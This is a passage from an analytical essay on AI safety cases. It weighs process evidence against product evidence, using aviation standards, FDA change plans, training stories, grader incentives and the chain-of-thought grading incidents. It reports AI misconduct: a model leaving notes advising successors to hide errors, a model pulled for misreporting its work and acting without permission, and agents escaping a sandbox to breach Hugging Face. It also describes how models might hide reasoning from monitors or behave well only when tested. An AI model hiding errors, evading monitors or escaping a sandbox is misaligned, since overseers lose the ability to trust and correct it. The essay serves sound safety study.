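| Original evaluator | 47.41% | 30.39% | 7.76% |
| Four separate critics | 12.72% | 6.68% | 3.88% |
| DoppelVet | 0.86% | 0.43% | 0% |

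With DoppelVet, only two of the 464 programs degraded, compared with 141 under the original evaluator. It also kept about 90% of the safe changes, so it didn't succeed simply by rejecting everything. But the simulated worlds were so small that the researchers could try every possible program, which made it easy to find a revealing alternative. When they used DoppelVet to choose written notes for customer-service agents, policy violations fell only from 40 to 34 in 176 conversations. The researchers also caution that preferring one change to another doesn't show that either is safe, since both may be harmful.

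*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence about what happens when an agent resumes changing itself after a repair. Suppose an agent accurately notes that one customer received a refund without a receipt, and later turns that harmless note into a general rule that is wrong and harmful. Deleting the note leaves the rule in place, along with any procedures the agent has since based on it. A researcher can demonstrate an attack by finding one route that works, but to show that a repair worked, they have to check everything the agent derived from the note, and check again after it has gone on learning.

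## Basing safety claims on the training procedure

A company that trains an AI system knows the data, the rewards and the order of the stages, but it can test only a sample of the finished network's behavior. It may therefore be inclined to base safety claims on the training procedure. Facts about how people made a system are called process evidence, while results from examining the system itself, such as test scores or a proof about its code, are called product evidence. Safety engineers were debating how much weight to give each kind long before large language models existed.

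### Seventy-one objectives and no failure rate

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing can't show this for software. If the true failure rate is $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95% confident that $\lambda$ is below one in a billion, testers would need about 3 billion hours (340,000 years) without a failure. A thousand computers running in parallel would still need 340 years.

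Aviation therefore relies heavily on how developers work. DO-178C (2011), the current standard for airborne software, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could cause a crash and 26 for software whose failure would have only minor effects. Developers must, for example, trace requirements to the code that implements them, and someone other than the author must check much of the work. Some objectives produce evidence about the software itself, such as test results. But meeting all 71 doesn't establish any particular failure rate, and the standard doesn't explain why meeting them should make software safe. Michael Holloway, a NASA researcher, later tried to reconstruct the missing argument.

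In 2003, Andy German of the British defence company QinetiQ reported on an analysis of military aircraft software that had already passed the previous version of the standard. The analysts still found errors, about 1% of which had safety implications. Error rates did not differ significantly between code written to the strictest level and code written to the next level down.

In *Software for Dependable Systems: Sufficient Evidence?* (2007), a committee of the US National Research Council recommended that developers state exactly which properties their system has, and under what assumptions about its surroundings, and then give direct evidence for those properties. The committee didn't think following a good process was enough, but it still considered a rigorous process essential, because without one nobody can be sure that the code the testers examined is the code in the aircraft.

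Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, had made a similar point in *Process and Product Certification Arguments* (2006). Suppose a manufacturer claims that a controller never opens two valves at once, and supplies a test report. The report is direct evidence about the product. But a reader who trusts it also trusts that the testers were competent, that their tools worked and that they tested the right version, which are all facts about the process. Habli and Kelly therefore wanted the main argument to be about the product, with arguments about the process attached to each piece of evidence to show why it should be trusted.

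### Approving a method of change in advance

A manufacturer that makes a significant change to an approved medical device, such as one that uses AI, normally needs a new approval from the FDA. Since a change in the law in December 2022, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without seeking approval for each one.

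The FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends that a plan contain

- a description of the planned modifications,
- a protocol for making them, which covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update, and
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each modification, and of all of them together.

For example, the maker of software that flags suspected bleeding on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. The maker would commit in advance to releasing a new version only if it catches at least 95% of bleeds and raises no more false alarms than the old one. It would run that test after every retraining and record any failures. Retraining the software to detect tumours as well would fall outside the plan and need a new submission.

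The FDA approves a training procedure here, but it still requires each retrained model to pass its own test rather than inferring from the procedure that the model is safe. This works because the device has one task and doctors can check its answers. A general-purpose AI system has no harmlessness criterion equivalent to "catches 95% of bleeds", and a sufficiently capable system might behave differently when it recognises a test. AI developers therefore need evidence from the training process more than device makers do, but it is harder for them to check that evidence against the finished model.

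### Training stories

Evan Hubinger, whose *Risks from Learned Optimization* supplied much of the vocabulary for the argument from evolution, proposed a format for such arguments in *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* (2021). He calls it a training story. It has two parts:

- The training goal describes what kind of algorithm the developers want the network to learn, and why a network running that algorithm would be safe and useful.
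- The training rationale explains why they expect this training procedure to produce that algorithm.

Suppose developers are training a network to tell cats from dogs. "A network that labels photographs correctly" is too vague a training goal, since many algorithms do that. "A network that looks for the features people look for, such as ear shape" is better because it implies that the network will handle unfamiliar photographs much as people do.

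Hubinger divides the rationale into constraints and nudges. A constraint is something that must be true of the network, for instance that it fits the training data if training reached zero error, or that its architecture can express the algorithm. A nudge is a reason to expect one algorithm that satisfies the constraints over another, such as a belief that gradient descent favours simple solutions. Constraints can be theorems, but they leave so many algorithms open that the rationale usually depends mostly on nudges, which are forecasts.

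The nudge in the cat example proved unreliable. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed standard image classifiers a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant. People labelled it a cat, but the networks tended to label it an elephant because training had made them rely on texture. The same networks labelled ordinary photographs very well, so test scores alone wouldn't have revealed the mistake in the story.

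A good reason to write down how training is supposed to have produced a property is that the explanation can then be tested. The statement "we trained it on labelled photographs" doesn't predict how the model will classify an image of a cat with elephant skin, so the result can't refute it.

### Arguing from what training rewards

Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) outlines three possible safety arguments. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The sketches concern a hypothetical model so capable that its developers can't rule out that it would deliberately underperform in tests, or pretend to have better motives than those it would later act on. Ordinary evidence from testing the finished model is then suspect, because the model could sabotage the tests.

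One sketch is an argument, based on what training rewarded, that the model had no reason to acquire hidden aims. If the argument worked, it would avoid the problem with testing, since a model can't retrospectively change what its training rewarded. Another sketch is based on monitoring the network's internal activity for signs of deception. That is product evidence, but it also depends on the process, because if the developers had used those signs as a training signal, the model might have learned to avoid triggering them. Habli and Kelly's test report had the same kind of dependence.

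Anthropic's post concedes that none of the sketches fully succeeds, and that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. To see where an argument from incentives might fail, take the conclusion that a model now in use won't deceive people about its work. It follows from these premises:

1. The developers ran the training procedure they describe.
2. That procedure never rewarded deception.
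3. A model whose training never rewarded deception won't deceive people.
4. Nothing since training has changed this.

Developers can deal with the last premise by repeating their tests after every change, much as the FDA requires. The other three are harder.

### Did training reward deception?

No developer sets out to reward lying, but a grader that believes a lie rewards it. (A grader is a program, often a language model, that scores what the system did.) Suppose an honest report of failure earns 0, and a false report of success earns 1 if the grader believes it and −1 if the grader catches it. If the grader catches a fraction $p$ of false reports, lying earns on average

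$$(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p,$$

which beats honesty whenever $p$ is below one half.

A grader that catches 90% of lies overall can meet this standard and still reward lying on some kinds of task. Across eleven equally common kinds, it might catch 98% of lies in ten and 10% in the other, perhaps long research reports that are hard to check. Lying on those reports would earn 0.8 on average. The developers would need to raise the penalty above 9 to make that average negative, and a penalty that large would also fall on honest reports that the grader misjudged. They would also have to know that the grader misses most lies in these reports, and they can estimate $p$ only from lies that somebody has identified.

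The claim that "training never rewarded deception" covers every kind of task in the training data, so it is fairly easy to refute and very hard to establish. The reports that have emerged are not reassuring. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and rule-breaking from users.

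Somebody is now going to test a claim of this kind from outside. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One is Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deceptive behaviour in AI systems. It will examine four claims:

- Training did not incentivise subversion.
- Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion don't elicit it.
- Models haven't attempted subversion during internal use.
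- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The first is about incentives, the second and third are about the product's behaviour, and the fourth is about whether anyone would notice if the others were wrong. Apollo's researchers will have access to training data, rewards, any records of the model's reasoning, and checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training).

The access has limits. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi's detailed blog post on the agreements, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its published reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In the same post, thezvi complains that none of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.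 If so, the claim that the developers ran the procedure they describe will get the least outside scrutiny.

### Does unrewarded behaviour stay away?

Even a complete record of a model's rewards wouldn't show that it lacks a trait. Nobody rewarded GPT-4o for saying that AI should enslave people, but it started saying so after Betley and colleagues fine-tuned it on insecure code. Before it receives any reward, a language model has already learned many things from human writing, including how people lie. A model can also pick up a trait by training on lists of numbers generated by another model that has it.

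A defender can weaken the premise to say that a model is unlikely to deceive people systematically if its training never rewarded deception. This is more plausible, since strategic deception seems to take skills and consistency that don't normally appear without practice. But the weaker premise is a prediction, and developers naturally support it by pointing to earlier models that they trained in the same way and that turned out well.

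### "Made the same way as earlier models"

A version of this problem arises in the theory of knowledge. Alvin Goldman proposed in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that mostly produces true beliefs. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman replied in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) that a single event belongs to many types of process. In their example, a woman called Smith looks out of a window one sunny afternoon and recognises a maple tree. She is using her eyes, using her eyes in good light, identifying a tree by its leaves, and forming a belief in the afternoon. These types of process are reliable to different degrees, so the theory can't determine whether her belief is justified until someone chooses one.

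Choosing the most detailed description doesn't help, because a type defined by every detail of the event has only one member. It is 100% reliable if Smith is right and 0% reliable if she is wrong.

A training run has the same difficulty. Suppose a company has trained 40 models and none had serious hidden faults. If the runs were independent and equally likely to go wrong, then after $n$ successes in a row the highest failure rate that the record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is

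$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The company's new run fits several descriptions:

| Description of the new run | Earlier runs that fit it | Highest failure rate left open |
|---|---|---|
| A language model trained by this company | 40 | 7% |
| … that learned to use tools on long tasks | 8 | 31% |
| … with this much reinforcement learning | 3 | 63% |
| … on this data with these graders | 0 | 100% |

The broad description in the first row has the most data, but most of those data come from runs unlike the new one. The last description is the most relevant but has no data. A company that wants to release the model will be inclined to use the broad description.

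Conee and Feldman wanted a principled way to pick the one correct type, and doubted that reliabilists had one. Developers don't need one. They can describe a training run by the features that affect the outcome and leave out those that nobody expects to matter, such as the day of the week. Experiments have shown that some unlikely features do matter, including the random seed for McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERTs and one line of the prompt in Anthropic's reward-hacking study. A cautious company could write its description before it sees the results, and use the most pessimistic row that a sceptic could reasonably defend.

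A difference in scale is the most likely reason for models from the same training procedure to behave differently. A model that can't recognise a test can't wait until the test is over to behave badly. Good behaviour by a hundred such models, in tests and in use, is therefore little evidence about how a larger model that can recognise tests will behave. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in September 2026, when it gave "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason why it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

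That month OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to a model it had launched weeks earlier. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems told the *Wall Street Journal* that the new model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to push ahead without permission. OpenAI found by testing the new model that it had lost some of its predecessor's good behaviour, however similar the two training procedures were.

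### When graders saw the reasoning

Developers can be mistaken about how they trained their own models. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that it had been mistaken about several.

Current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI monitors this reasoning because it often reveals an intention to cheat. If a grader penalizes a model for thinking about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it, so OpenAI had a policy of not letting graders see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

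OpenAI then built an automated system to look for breaches of this policy and ran it on past training runs. Its report, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, lists several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose reasoning had been shown to some graders. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well monitors could detect misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it kept the policy.

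Outsiders had also been mistaken. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use untrustworthy AI systems safely, had criticised Anthropic for the same error in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, and had applauded OpenAI there for apparently avoiding it.

Redwood saw a draft of OpenAI's report and published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI had two main pieces of evidence that the breach did little harm. The graders gave much the same scores whether or not they could see the reasoning, and a measure of how well monitors could detect misbehaviour stayed roughly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found that this measure didn't change.

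Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI, but described how the damage could be real even if both results held. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. Suppose the model's reasoning mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader penalized the model only in those cases. The penalty would then apply to 15 in every million training attempts. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) Over a very large training run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the wish without losing it. The rest of its reasoning would look the same, so the monitoring measure wouldn't change.

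The comparison of graders couldn't exclude this either. As a baseline, OpenAI measured how often two graders with slightly different instructions agreed when neither saw the reasoning. If such graders disagree 3% of the time, an extra 1% of disagreement from seeing the reasoning could go unnoticed. Redwood guessed that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens. In that case, 1% of the affected 1.5% would be 1.5 billion tokens, which may be more reinforcement learning than most published experiments on the subject have used.

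OpenAI had also run experiments that deliberately let graders see the reasoning. All but one affected more samples than the accident did in any released model, and the kinds of reasoning that OpenAI checked didn't change. Redwood found this convincing for those kinds, but thought rare admissions of bad motives might respond differently and suggested experiments aimed at them.

Redwood judged that the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the breach would otherwise have caused. Redwood put the chance that the models had learned to suppress signs of bad aims at perhaps 3%, but said the evidence would not satisfy a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

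How long the error lasted matters more here than how much harm it did. OpenAI cared about its rule against showing graders a model's reasoning, wrote it down and controlled every part of the system, but several released models were trained in breach of it before anyone noticed. Anthropic's equivalent error exposed the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three models. At either company, people writing a safety case that relied on "no grader saw the reasoning" would have believed that claim even though it was false. The claim therefore needs its own evidence, such as logs that an automated scanner and an outside auditor can check.

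The rule also guarantees less than it seems to. Redwood points out that models trained on earlier models' outputs may inherit the earlier models' habits of reasoning, and that rewarding final answers can change how a model reasons even if no grader sees the reasoning. Either effect might matter more than the accident did.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Between May and September, the risk moved to an earlier stage. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that risks now emerge during development. A safety case written just before release comes too late to address these risks.

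In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

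Its main items are of three kinds:

| Guideline | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Review the training data, with AI agents and by hand | Training |
| Tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment | Training |
| Hide the model's reasoning from graders | Training |
| Attack the sandbox with partly trained models, and close the gaps | Surroundings |
| Monitor the model live, alert a person and pause the run automatically | Surroundings |
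| Store transcripts where nobody can alter them | Surroundings |
| Give several senior managers a veto over the run | Surroundings |
| Measure how often the model recognises a test, and stop above a threshold | Product |
| Run alignment evaluations and worst-case stress tests | Product |

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the model can act without reaching other systems. Like a clamp on an insulin pump, it doesn't depend on what the model learned. Unlike with the clamp, a capable model can look for a way out, which is why OpenAI wants its own models to attack the sandbox first. Those attacks can reveal gaps, but they can't show that none exist, because the attacking models may miss some in the time they have.

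The items about training all bear on whether the run rewarded the wrong things, and their value depends on whether people carried them out. The item about unalterable transcripts is about surroundings, but it supports the training items because it lets an investigator find out afterwards what the model did and what the graders saw.

Product tests are weaker evidence when the model recognises them as tests. Suppose a model passes all 1,000 tests of its honesty. If it mistook them all for real work, its failure rate on similar work is probably below 0.3%. If it recognised 900 of them as tests, only the other 100 are good evidence, and the limit rises to about 3%. Developers detect recognition partly by reading the model's reasoning, so detection is less reliable if graders have taught the model to leave some thoughts out of that reasoning.

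Some of the less technical items may matter as much. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the managers responsible for a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, and a run should pause if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace everything a misaligned model contributed to, such as data it generated or answers it graded, so that they can remove its influence from later models. Such tracing is a sensible response because models can pass traits to their successors, but finding everything that came from one model is difficult.

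### Relying on the surroundings

*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) shows how little OpenAI yet relies on facts about training. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use and release, and conducts a safety review before each move to the next stage. It says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring. It now trains its leading models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape or to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Alignment becomes more important as a model gains wider access.

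That order makes sense, because the sandbox protects people while the developers collect evidence about the product. But it means that safety depends most on alignment once the model leaves the sandbox, when a mistake would do the most damage. The review before each stage therefore needs good evidence about the product. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation before wider internal use (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that such tests can stop a release, but they still have the weakness that Anthropic's sketches were meant to address.

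The blogger thezvi welcomes the September guidelines and considers them far ahead of current practice, but doubts that meeting them all would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems. One worry is that the guidelines list risks and address each in turn, which gives no protection against a risk nobody listed.

### A complaint from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI safety cases in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Habli had argued for combining process and product evidence twenty years earlier. They say that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case, which British nuclear engineers introduced in 1965, but not most of the method. In established industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. AI safety cases are mostly arguments that a finished model is safe to release because testers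 couldn't make it do anything dangerous.

They compare this with aerospace, where an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". For AI, they want the safety case to cover decisions such as changing the training data to limit knowledge of weapons, or choosing an architecture whose reasoning people can read. They warn that otherwise a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made.

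They also object to a template that supports the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack with evidence but no argument connecting the two. The guidelines for training could be misused in the same way if someone cited "we reviewed the data" as evidence that "the model won't sabotage our code" without explaining how the first supports the second.

Feakins and colleagues are a little harsh on some of the work they criticize. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), one of the papers they discuss, says that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counts training and fine-tuning as development. They acknowledge only briefly that the paper touches on the whole life of a system. OpenAI's guidelines come closer to their position by requiring documentation before training continues. Feakins and colleagues would probably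 still object that a separate case for reinforcement learning splits up a process whose stages affect one another, since they make that objection to a proposal for a separate pretraining safety case.

As Feakins and colleagues argue, a safety case should include decisions made during development, but these decisions are weaker evidence about an AI than about an aircraft. An engineer who thickens a wing spar can calculate how much more load it will bear, so the decision is good evidence about the wing. An AI developer who removes a document from the training data or adjusts a grader can't calculate how this will affect the network's motives. Until somebody can, a record of careful decisions is mainly evidence about the developers rather than the network.

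Austin Long, a doctoral student in York's safety research community, argues along these lines in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026). He thinks that applying the standard methods to a highly capable AI system soon raises unsolved scientific problems. For example, the methods begin by drawing a boundary between the system, which the designer controls, and its environment, and by stating the conditions in which the system will operate. A brake designer can do both before building anything. OpenAI's agents crossed the boundary that the company drew around them in July.
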